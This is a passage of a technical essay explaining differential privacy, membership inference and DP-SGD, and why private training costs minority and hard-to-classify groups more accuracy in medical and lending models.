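# Differential privacy and errors on minority groups in medical and lending models

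## Differential privacy, private training and ways to measure harm to a group

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have since adopted it. In machine learning, it lets a hospital or bank train a model on its records with a provable limit on what anyone can learn from the model about a particular patient or borrower. The usual training method deliberately makes the information it takes from each record less precise, which reduces the model's accuracy. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that under-represented groups can lose much more accuracy than others. How much this should concern a hospital or lender depends on what the guarantee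 covers and how harm is measured.

### Why a trained model can leak its training records

A trained model's behaviour can reveal whose records it was trained on. Models are often slightly more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, and a membership inference attack uses that difference to infer whether a given person's record was in the training set. *BCFL-DAI-PUB*, a 2026 study of credit-risk models, uses a very simple version. The attacker computes the model's loss on a person's record (a number for how far the prediction lies from the known outcome) and guesses "member" if the loss is below the median for a reference population. Stronger attacks use reference models to estimate how confident a model should be if it was trained with the record and if it was trained without it, then test which estimate better fits the model's actual confidence.

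Such an attacker already holds at least part of a person's record, so the attacker learns only that the record was in the training data. That alone can reveal something sensitive. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training data has cancer. A lender's training set presumably consists of its past customers, so membership shows that a person borrowed there. If the set were built from defaulted loans, membership would also show that the person defaulted.

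*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference threatens privacy only if the attack is very precise and discloses something that population statistics do not already reveal. If the training data cover a whole country, for example, everyone already knows who is in them. Knolle and colleagues concede much of this for models trained on a general population, but their audit shows that a low average success rate can hide a high risk to individual patients. For each of seven clinical datasets, they trained 200 models on random subsets of patients and measured, for every record, how reliably an attacker could distinguish the models trained on it from the rest. Average success was often close to guessing, but for a few patients it was nearly perfect. In emergency-department data, some patients stayed highly exposed even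 when the attacker knew only basics such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Among the most exposed 1% of those records, patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) appeared 126% more often than in the dataset as a whole, and Black patients 31% more often.

Removing names from data is not enough to protect people's privacy. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital usually de-identifies data by deleting 18 categories of identifier. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out that such rules govern how data is handled and give little guidance on leaks through a model. They add that the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for memorisation or membership inference. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers lenders as well as hospitals and applies to data from which someone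 could reasonably identify a person. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links that standard to the most important attacks, which pick out some members of the training set with very few false alarms.

### What the guarantee allows

Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

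$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability that training produces any given set of model weights, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

A survey method from 1965 is a simple example of differential privacy. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. Respondents therefore say yes with probability 3/4 if their true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon=\log 3\approx 1.1$ (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*). Each answer is only weak evidence of the respondent's true answer, but the surveyor can estimate the overall share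 of people whose true answer is yes.

At $\varepsilon=1$, setting $\delta$ aside, one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as probable. At $\varepsilon=8$ the factor is about 2,981. Suppose an attacker tries to identify members, the people whose records are in the training data, and wrongly flags 10% of non-members. Blind guessing would then identify 10% of members. At $\varepsilon=1$ the attacker can identify at most 27%. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives a cap of 99.95% at $\varepsilon=8$. But a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ describes the standard training method only crudely. When Gomez and colleagues computed the full trade-off for an image classifier trained at $\varepsilon=8$, the true cap was 61%. By their conversion, the cap at $\varepsilon=1$ is roughly 16%. These caps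 are for a worst-case attacker, and real attackers should mostly do worse.

By convention, $\varepsilon\le 1$ counts as strong protection, values above 1 and up to 10 as reasonable, and values above 10 as offering little formal protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) repeats these tiers for synthetic data. "Reasonable" is a lenient label for a 61% ceiling when the training data come from a cancer clinic.

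A quoted $\varepsilon$ can overstate patients' privacy if $\delta$ is too large or if the guarantee covers single records rather than patients. In the worst case, each of $n$ records has a chance $\delta$ of outright exposure, so $\delta n$ records are exposed on average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) therefore recommends a $\delta$ far below $1/n$. With 100,000 patients, the common choice of $10^{-5}$ would allow one expected exposure, although the usual noise mechanisms do not fail so abruptly. If a patient contributes 20 scans and a guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$ covers each scan, the implied guarantee for the patient is a much weaker $\varepsilon=40$. Knolle and colleagues found that, at $\varepsilon=1$ per record, attacks on some patients with several records exceeded the per-record bound.

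Nobody can weaken the guarantee by using or changing the finished model unless they consult the private records again. Let $g$ be any operation on the finished model, such as querying it a million times, compressing it or moving its decision threshold. Then $g(M(D))$ falls in a set $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ falls in the set of models that $g$ maps into $T$. The definition already covers every set of models, so the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, states this rule correctly in its theory section, but its discussion wrongly counts ordinary queries to a finished model against the privacy budget. Further training on the same patients does use more of the budget, as does tuning the threshold for one group on those patients' records, because budgets add up over repeated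 uses of the data.

### DP-SGD, step by step

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes for each a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights should move to change the loss on that example fastest. It then shifts the weights a little way against the average gradient, so that the loss falls. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the private version that became standard, DP-SGD:

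1. Draw a random batch in which each of the $N$ records appears with probability $L/N$, so that the batch holds $L$ records on average.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record separately.
3. Clip it. If its length exceeds the clipping bound $C$, shrink it to length $C$ and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
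5. Divide by $L$ and move the weights $\theta$ against the result, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$.
6. Record the privacy spent so far.

Steps 2 to 5 make up a single update:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{L}\left[\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C\right)}+\mathcal N\!\left(0,\sigma^2C^2 I\right)\right].$$

With $C=1$, clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged and shrinks a gradient of length 10 to length 1. Adding or removing one record therefore changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, so noise in proportion to $C$ is enough to hide the record's effect. Without clipping, a single unusual record could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The final model is computed only from the noisy sums, so it has the same privacy guarantee as they do.

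The accounting method used in the last step can substantially change the reported privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues considered a run of 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The best general theorem then available gave a bound of $\varepsilon\approx 9.34$, while their own accounting method gave 1.26 for the same training. Part of the difference between two published budgets may therefore come from how they were calculated rather than from how much privacy the training protects.

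Gomez and colleagues reproduce accuracy results for private training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained from scratch reached 81.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$ and 56.8% at $\varepsilon=1$. Networks first trained on a large public image collection reached 96.7% and 94.7% at the same two values. These figures are averages over all the test images, so they don't show whose images the networks got wrong.

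### Who gets the protection and who gets the errors

The inequality protects people in the training data, but it contains no term for accuracy or for people the model is used on later. A patient whose scan a private model misreads may never have contributed a record, and so may be harmed by a protection that only others received. Every person in the training set gets the same $\varepsilon$, however unusual they are, but the inequality does not guarantee equal accuracy for later patients or applicants.

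Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards agency, observes that small groups in a dataset tend to stand out and may need more noise to protect them. The groups that Knolle and colleagues found most exposed therefore stand to gain the most privacy from private training, but they may also lose the most accuracy. A fair judgement has to consider both the privacy gain and the accuracy loss, so it needs a way to measure that loss.

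### Five measures of a gap between groups

$Y$ is the true outcome (1 if the patient has the disease), $\hat Y$ is the model's decision, and $A$ is the group. Each measure below is the difference in one quantity between two groups.

| Measure | Quantity compared | What a gap means in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | $\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid A)$ | More mistakes of any kind in one group |
| AUROC gap | Chance that the model scores a random sick member of the group above a random healthy one | Poorer ranking of the sick above the healthy |
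| Equal opportunity | $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A)$ | More missed disease |
| False-positive gap | $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A)$ | More false alarms |
| Demographic parity | $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A)$ | More people flagged, rightly or wrongly |

When there are more than two groups, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses the largest accuracy difference between any two of them. Some papers, including *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), call the last measure statistical parity.

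The five measures can give conflicting results for the same model. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never flags anyone is 98% accurate but misses every case. AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold, so two groups can have equal AUROCs but very different rates of missed disease at the threshold a clinic uses. Demographic parity does not depend on whether predictions are correct, and Mohammadi and colleagues warn against requiring it across age groups when the disease is more common in one of them. In lending, the meaning of a false positive depends on the labels. If 1 stands for "will default", a false positive is a good borrower who is refused a loan. None of the five measures checks calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

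### An existing gap and a change in the gap

Non-private models have gaps too. A private model that is ten points less accurate for one group may simply have inherited those ten points from the data. To isolate the effect of privacy one needs a comparable non-private model, with the same records and architecture and equally careful tuning, and then a subtraction:

$$\text{privacy-induced change}=(\text{acc}_a-\text{acc}_b)_{\text{private}}-(\text{acc}_a-\text{acc}_b)_{\text{non-private}} .$$

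Rearranged, this is the accuracy that group $b$ lost to privacy minus the accuracy that group $a$ lost. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) calls each group's lost accuracy its privacy cost. It also uses a version based on the loss function, called excessive risk, which is the extra expected loss a group suffers because the training was private. The paper reports the difference between groups as an absolute value, which doesn't show which group had the higher cost, so it is useful to report each group's cost too.

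They are worth having for another reason, which some invented numbers make plain. Suppose a hospital compares an ordinary model with two private ones.

| Model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap | Change in gap | Errors per 1,000 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 95% | 85% | 10 points | – | 150 |
| Private, heavy noise | 75% | 72% | 3 points | −7 points | 280 |
| Private, light noise | 94% | 80% | 14 points | +4 points | 200 |

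The heavily noised model has the smallest gap of the three, but it makes 130 more errors per 1,000 people in group B than the model without privacy. The gap shrank only because group A's errors rose even more. The lightly noised model widens the gap and protects the training records less, but it makes fewer errors in both groups than the heavily noised model. A model that flips a coin has no gap on any of the five measures. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the worse-off group's own accuracy has not fallen.

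Sampling error can also mislead. If the test set holds only 100 people from group B and the model is right for 80% of them, the margin of error is about eight points either way, larger than the four-point change in the table. This problem is worst for small groups, and DP-SGD adds more randomness from one training run to the next.

### Two senses of "disparate impact"

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's title, and in most of the research that followed, "disparate impact" means that a model's performance falls more for one group than for another. The groups need not be legally protected; they can be rare classes of image. In law, the term means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, such as a lending rule that never mentions race but turns away more applicants of one race. Mohammadi and colleagues also list a "disparate impact ratio", which divides one group's rate of favourable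 decisions by another's and does not measure accuracy.

A model can show the statistical kind of harm even when approval rates don't change. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom would repay a loan. A non-private model approves 550 of those 600, along with 50 applicants who would default. A private model approves 450 who would repay and 150 who would default. Both models approve 60% of the group, so comparing approval rates would show no difference. But the private model's accuracy is 70% rather than 90%, and it denies loans to 100 more people who would have repaid.

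## How clipping and noise weaken learning from small or difficult groups

DP-SGD can reduce accuracy far more for one group than another, even though it applies the same clipping bound and noise to every record. Groups differ in how many records they have in a batch, how large those records' gradients are and how closely the gradients align in direction. These differences affect how much of a group's influence remains after clipping and noise in each training step.

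### A worked batch

This example uses a batch of 256 records. The model already predicts the majority group fairly well, so that group's 250 records have short gradients, with length 0.5. The other six records come from a minority group that the model still predicts badly, and their gradients have length 10. The example assumes that the gradients within each group all point the same way and that the two groups' directions are perpendicular. The table shows how one training step with a clipping bound of $C=1$ and a noise multiplier of $\sigma=0.8$ affects each group.

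| | Majority (250 records) | Minority (6 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each gradient | 0.5 | 10 |
| Summed pull before clipping | 125 | 60 |
| Summed pull after clipping | 125 | 6 |
| Pull divided by the noise in that direction | 156 | 7.5 |

Clipping leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but shrinks the minority's by nine tenths, so the minority's share of the total falls from about a third to less than a twentieth.

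A larger clipping bound would not strengthen the minority's signal relative to the noise, because the noise grows in proportion to the bound. At $C=10$ the minority keeps its full pull of 60, but the noise rises to 8, so the ratio is again 7.5, while the majority's ratio falls to 16. In general, a group with $k$ records in the batch has a pull of at most $kC$ against noise of $\sigma C$, so its ratio cannot exceed $k/\sigma$. For six records, the maximum is 7.5 at any clipping bound.

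The ratio of 7.5 assumes that the minority's six clipped gradients all point in the same direction. If they were perpendicular to each other, their combined pull would be only $\sqrt 6\approx 2.4$, and the ratio would be about 3. The noise also pushes the model in every other direction. In a network with 431,000 weights, the total length of the noise is about 525, more than four times the majority's pull.

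### The effect in faces, tweets, wildlife photographs and typed text

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked for unequal losses in several realistic tasks. They aimed for $\varepsilon<10$ with $\delta=10^{-6}$ and met that target in every task except the language task.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image network to classify gender using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The 5,000 test images had the same split, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people, too few to measure the drop precisely. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different image collection, and differences between the collections may account for part of the result.

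"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" trained an age classifier on 60,000 faces and measured its accuracy on 72 subgroups combining age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to do worse on the smaller subgroups. Accuracy fell most on the classes where the non-private model was already weakest, a pattern the paper calls "the poor get poorer".

The next task was to label tweets as positive or negative. The training data held 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. After two days of training, the private model could not match the non-private one, so the researchers made the task easier by adding a special emoji to 90% of the tweets. The emoji depended on the tweet's sentiment and dialect. All the models then learned the standard-English tweets almost perfectly, but the private ones, at $\varepsilon=3.87$ and $\varepsilon=8.99$,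 lost much more accuracy on African-American English.

In this experiment, a model could label most tweets correctly from the added emoji alone. Each standard-English emoji appeared in about 27,000 training tweets, and each African-American English emoji in about 450. The result is therefore good evidence that models learn a rare marker slowly under private training, but weaker evidence about how private models handle the dialect itself.

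An experiment on wildlife photographs used 60,000 images from the iNaturalist collection in eight broad classes, ranging from 20,574 birds to 1,119 ray-finned fishes. At $\varepsilon=4.67$ the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognised them well even though they were relatively rare in the training data. Private training took about four days, so the researchers ran it in full with only one choice of settings, which included a batch size of just 32 images. By the arithmetic in the worked example, batches this small are especially bad for rare classes, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

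The language experiment concerned complicated data rather than a small group. It used federated learning, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends back only the change in the weights. The private version clips each user's change and adds noise to the sum. On Reddit posts from 80,000 users, the private models predicted the next word correctly just over 18% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the non-private model. But the private model's predictions were worse than the non-private model's for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words, and much better for people with very small vocabularies.

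Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to how a language model learns. Early in training, it predicts only the most common words. Users who write simply produce small, similar updates that are not clipped, while complex writing produces large updates that clipping shrinks and noise then obscures. The private model therefore tends to predict very common words. The gain for tiny vocabularies is partly an artefact of replacing emojis, symbols and rare words with a single placeholder, which is easy to predict. In their introduction, the researchers say that the private model is worse for users with bigger vocabularies, but in their detailed results the private and non-private models were about equally accurate for the largest vocabularies.

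### Clipping and noise, separately and together

To find the cause, they used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that is quick to train on. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Their settings, $C=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$ with batches of 256, gave $\varepsilon=6.23$. They then switched clipping and noise on and off.

| Training | Accuracy on the rare digit 8 | Length of the 8s' average gradient |
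|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then a quick drop |
| Both (DP-SGD) | 77% | Up to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its training examples, was 99% without differential privacy and 98% with it. Privacy widened the gap between the digits by 19 points, from 2 to 21, almost entirely because accuracy on the 8s fell.

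Noise explains only part of the harm. Noise and clipping, each used alone, lowered the score on the 8s by four points. If the two effects simply added up, DP-SGD, which uses both, would have scored 89%, but it scored 77%.

The worked batch helps explain why clipping and noise do more harm together than separately. A random batch contains only two or three 8s. With noise alone, an 8 that the model misreads still has a gradient of length 20 or more, far larger than the noise of 0.8. With clipping alone, each 8 contributes a gradient of length 1 at most, but there is no noise to obscure it, and many small steps in the right direction add up. With both, a gradient of at most 1 is combined with noise of 0.8. The model keeps misreading the 8s, so their gradients stay long, and clipping keeps discarding most of that length. A hospital or lender can't avoid this by using only one of the two, because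 neither clipping nor noise alone gives a privacy guarantee.

Other settings did not close the gap. It was at least 20 points at every noise level tested, compared with under 3 points without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget. Longer training also used more of the budget, without narrowing the gap. With only 50 examples of the digit, the private model could not learn it at all within $\varepsilon<10$.

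The experiment mixes the effects of rarity and difficulty. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the 8 as their rare digit because the non-private model misclassified it more often than any other digit, usually as a 3 or a 9. We therefore can't tell how much of the 19 points was due to rarity.

### How much each part adds to a group's loss

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out what clipping and noise each contribute to a group's excessive risk. They compare one DP-SGD step with one ordinary step from the same weights, and approximate the loss nearby by its slope and curvature. The extra expected loss of group $a$ is then $R_a^{\text{clip}}+R_a^{\text{noise}}$, where

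$$R_a^{\text{clip}}\approx\eta\,\langle g_a,\;g-\bar g\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\bar g_B^{\top}H_a\bar g_B\big]-\mathbb E\big[g_B^{\top}H_a g_B\big]\Big),$$

$$R_a^{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,C^2\sigma^2 .$$

Here $g_a$ is the group's average gradient, $g$ is the average over the whole dataset, and $g_B$ is the average over a batch. A bar marks the same quantity after clipping. $H_a$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss, and its trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$ sums the curvature over all the weights. The derivation adds the noise to the averaged gradient. If the noise is instead added to the sum, as in the update rule given earlier, the noise term must be divided by $L^2$.

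The first part of the clipping term usually matters most. It depends on the inner product of the group's gradient and the part of the average gradient that clipping removed. In the worked batch, clipping removes $(60-6)/256\approx0.21$ from the average gradient in the minority's direction. Multiplied by the minority's gradient length of 10, that gives an extra loss of about $2.1\eta$ in a single step. The majority's extra loss is zero. A group can gain from clipping if its gradient points against the removed part.

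The noise term depends on curvature. A random push does no harm where a group's loss is flat. Where the loss curves upwards, a push either way from the bottom raises it, so noise that averages to zero still raises the loss on average. For a simple linear classifier, a record's contribution to the trace is proportional to

$$\lVert x\rVert^2\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big),$$

where $x$ is the record's list of input values and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. The bracket is 0.5 for an applicant whom the model rates as equally likely to repay or default, and about 0.02 for one it is 99% sure about. Other things being equal, noise therefore costs a group of borderline cases about 25 times as much as a group of clear ones. Large input values also matter, because they lengthen the gradient as well as raising the curvature.

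Tran and colleagues tested these ideas on eight datasets of tabular records, including loan defaults and strokes, with groups such as men and women or older and younger customers. Groups with longer gradients had higher excessive risk. In three of the datasets, they also changed the groups' relative sizes by dropping records, and found no noticeable effect on gradient length or excessive risk. They concluded that group size is only a minor factor, which is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment.

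Their theorem about clipping can't settle the matter. It gives a condition under which clipping is sure to harm group $a$ more than group $b$. With $p_a$ and $p_b$ as the groups' shares of the data, the condition is

$$\lVert g_a\rVert\Big(p_a-\frac{p_a^2}{2}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac52\,C+\lVert g_b\rVert\Big(1+p_b+\frac{p_b^2}{2}\Big).$$

In the worked batch, the left side of the condition is 0.23 and the right side is 3.73, so the theorem does not apply, even though the minority plainly suffers more from clipping. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it becomes harder to meet as group $a$ shrinks. With six records out of 256, the minority's gradients would need a length of about 160 to meet it. The theorem therefore often does not apply to the groups of most concern in medicine and lending.

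The theorem also assumes a convex loss (one with no separate valleys in which training can get stuck), a small learning rate and batch gradients that vary little. Neural networks do not meet the first assumption. The two-part formula requires only a loss with well-defined second derivatives, but it describes a single training step. After a thousand steps, the private and non-private models have different weights, so adding up the single-step terms does not give the final difference between the models.

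### Clipping changes the direction of a step

Clipping individual gradients can shorten a batch's combined gradient and change its direction. Esipova and colleagues, in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the change in direction is the main cause of the unequal loss of accuracy across groups.

In the worked batch, clipping shortens the combined gradient from 139 to 125 and changes its direction. Before clipping, the gradient points about 26 degrees away from the majority's direction, towards the minority's. After clipping, the angle is less than 3 degrees. A slightly higher learning rate would make up for the lost length, but no learning rate can correct the direction, so the model moves almost entirely where the majority's records push it.

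To compare the two errors, Esipova and colleagues trained two digit classifiers without noise, again limiting the 8s to about 1% of the data. One model took steps with the correct direction and the clipped length, while the other used the clipped direction and the correct length.

| Error in each step | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 | Loss on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.005 |
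| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.518 |

The wrong direction was worse for both digits, and much worse for the rare one. The paper also derives a condition for when changes of direction harm group $a$ more than group $b$:

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\bar g_B\rVert(\cos\theta_a-\cos\bar\theta_a)\big]>\frac{\lVert g_b\rVert}{\lVert g_a\rVert}\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert\bar g_B\rVert(\cos\theta_b-\cos\bar\theta_b)\big]+\frac{\mathbb E\lVert\bar g_B\rVert^2}{\lVert g_a\rVert}.$$

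Here $\theta_a$ is the angle between the group's gradient and the batch's gradient before clipping, and $\bar\theta_a$ is the angle after clipping. The worked batch easily meets this condition, with about 0.19 on the left and 0.02 on the right. The new theorem improves on the earlier one by keeping track of angles, which Tran and colleagues had replaced with worst-case values. On Adult, a census dataset with income as the outcome, clipping harmed one group more throughout training. The older bound did not show this at any step, while the new one was close to the true difference.

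The proof still assumes a convex loss and a small learning rate, and it covers only one step at a time. There is also more than one way to divide the damage between length and direction. The paper's main version counts any interaction between them as a direction error, and its appendix gives an alternative.

Esipova and colleagues' claim that changes of direction are the most significant cause of unequal harm under DP-SGD is a larger problem, because the experiment in the table compares only two effects of clipping and leaves out noise. They reason that noise has an average of zero, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps, while errors of direction build up. But the noise term of Tran and colleagues does not cancel, because curvature turns noise into extra loss at every step. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ablation, accuracy on the rare digit was 93% with clipping alone, including all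 its changes of direction, and fell to 77% only when noise was added. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the change in direction is the more harmful of clipping's two effects. Direction clearly matters in full DP-SGD too, since a training method that Esipova and colleagues built on this idea recovers much of the rare digit's accuracy with the noise still present.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

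Both analyses make the awkward assumption of convexity. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) avoids it by studying a small neural network on artificial data simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random noise. Every class has a common feature and a rare one, so the examples with the rare feature form a minority group within their class.

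Their bound on a group's test loss depends on three quantities:

- The feature-to-noise ratio, $F=\lVert u\rVert/s$, compares the size of the group's feature $u$ with the standard deviation $s$ of the privacy noise in each update.
- The clipping factor, $\Lambda=C/(\lVert u\rVert+v)$, shows how severely clipping shrinks the group's gradients. Here $v$ is the typical length of the noise patch.
- The group share, $\gamma$, is the group's expected fraction of the training data.

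After $T$ steps on $n$ training examples, with $m$ neurons for each class, the theorem gives

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;e^{-\Omega\left(\Lambda\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2T/m\right)}\cdot(\text{initial loss})\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\gamma\,\Lambda}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{m}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,F}\right).$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ omit constant factors. The first term shrinks as training goes on, and the second shrinks with more data. The last term comes from the privacy protection and grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, because under a fixed privacy budget, taking more steps requires more noise in each one. This is consistent with the finding that longer training did not help the rare digit.

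The privacy term becomes easier to read when the noise is written as in DP-SGD, with $s=\sigma C/L$ for batches of $L$ records. The group then has $k=\gamma L$ records in an average batch, and the term is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{k}\left(1+\frac{v}{\lVert u\rVert}\right).$$

The clipping bound $C$ cancels out, leaving the reciprocal of the ceiling from the worked batch, multiplied by a difficulty factor. The privacy term is twice as large for a group with half as many records, or for one whose difficulty factor is twice as large because its identifying feature is weak compared with the rest of the input.

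This also helps explain why the theories seem to conflict. Tran and colleagues treat large input values as a risk, while here a larger feature always lowers the privacy term. The effect depends on which part of the input is large. Extra length in the irrelevant part makes clipping harsher and gives the model nothing useful to learn. A longer feature also makes clipping more likely, but it strengthens the signal.

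An upper bound can't prove that a group does badly, since the true loss may be far below it. Xu and Chen therefore add a lower bound on the expected loss. This bound also contains a privacy term that rises as the group's share falls or its feature weakens. But it has no clipping factor, so the two bounds together do not prove that clipping raises a group's loss. The lower bound also subtracts an error of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which can cancel the privacy term when the dataset is small.

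The theorem also assumes conditions that may not hold in practice. Each batch must contain a fixed fraction of the dataset, and the features must be much larger than both kinds of noise. The theorem further assumes that only the network's first layer is trained and that all the features are perpendicular to each other. This last assumption rules out groups that resemble one another, such as 8s and 3s, or a rare disease that looks like a common one on a scan.

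The experiments agree with the theorem but test it only loosely. On artificial data, groups with stronger features had lower loss, and the differences between groups widened as the noise increased. Two groups that each made up 22% of the data still differed, so size can't explain the difference between them. For real images, Xu and Chen weakened the features by adding a border around each picture and shrinking the result back to the original size. At $\varepsilon=3$, the private models' accuracy fell from 97% with no border to 86% with the widest border on MNIST, and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. However, smaller objects are harder for any model to recognise, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from privacy without non-private results for the same pictures.

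### Small groups and difficult groups

The effects of a group's size and difficulty are hard to separate because small groups are often difficult too. In a set of celebrity photographs that Esipova and colleagues used for gender classification, people wearing glasses made up 12% of the pictures of men and 2% of those of women. They were harder to classify even without private training. Private training at $\varepsilon=2.49$ lowered accuracy by 15.7 points for them and 9.3 points for everyone else, and either the group's size or its difficulty could explain the difference.

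Xu and Chen kept 3,000 examples of every other MNIST digit and changed only the number of 5s. At $\varepsilon=3$, accuracy on the 5s was 97% with 3,000 examples, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. Some of that fall would happen without privacy, but they report no non-private models for comparison. Their 93% is far above the 77% that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found with 500 examples of the digit 8 under a looser privacy budget. Esipova and colleagues, with about 500 examples of the 8 and $\varepsilon=5.9$, got only 26%, although their non-private model reached just 84%. The harm therefore depends on more than the number of examples. The choice of digit, the network and the training settings also matter a great deal, which may help explain why some later studies found little or no effect.

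The clearest evidence on the effect of difficulty comes from comparing typical and unusual examples of the same class. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored each test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much it added to the variation within its class. Models trained without privacy were almost equally accurate on the most typical and the most unusual images, but at $\varepsilon=8$ accuracy was much lower on the unusual ones. Class size can't explain this result, because every class contains both kinds of image.

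In the paper's theory, a network can classify an image correctly by learning the feature that the whole class shares, or by memorising finer patterns that help when the shared feature is faint. In the simulations, non-private training did both to a similar degree. Private training still learned strong shared features well, but memorised far less. The theorem does not prove that unusual examples must have higher error, as the paper concludes, because it only compares upper bounds on the error, and examples with a higher bound can still have a lower error. The experiments support the claim better.

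An unusual example can also be seen as a member of a small, unlabelled group. A crossed 7 belongs to a large class, but few training examples resemble it, so only a handful of gradients help the model learn to recognise it. The same may be true of a patient from a well-represented ethnic group whose disease takes a rare form. A hospital that checks accuracy only by ethnicity would not measure accuracy for that patient's group.

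Groups can also be difficult because they resemble another group. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) treats such "confusable" groups, which may be large, separately from minorities. Their records lie close to the boundary with the other group. According to the analysis of Tran and colleagues, the loss curves most near this boundary, so a small random shift in the weights can change many predictions for a confusable group.

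Resemblance between groups may also explain why shrinking a group had so little effect in the experiments of Tran and colleagues. Their groups were mostly men and women, or older and younger people, and the model predicted the same outcome for both. If income and past repayments predict default in much the same way for both sexes, the model also learns about women from men's records, and the women's gradients mostly point the same way as the men's. Losing some of the women's records then does little harm. However, a model can learn to recognise an 8 only from images of 8s. By this reasoning, private training should harm a small group most when its outcomes depend on signs that are rare or misleading in everyone else, such as a symptom that only its members show or a source of income that few other borrowers have.

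## Whether private learning must fail rare cases

DP-SGD is only one way to train a private model, so a better method might avoid its unequal losses. But there is an argument that every private method must fail some people:

1. Some cases are so rare that the training data contain only one record like them, or a few.
2. A model can predict such cases well only by relying on those few records.
3. Differential privacy limits how much a model can rely on any one record.
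4. A private model must therefore make more mistakes on such cases than a non-private model needs to.

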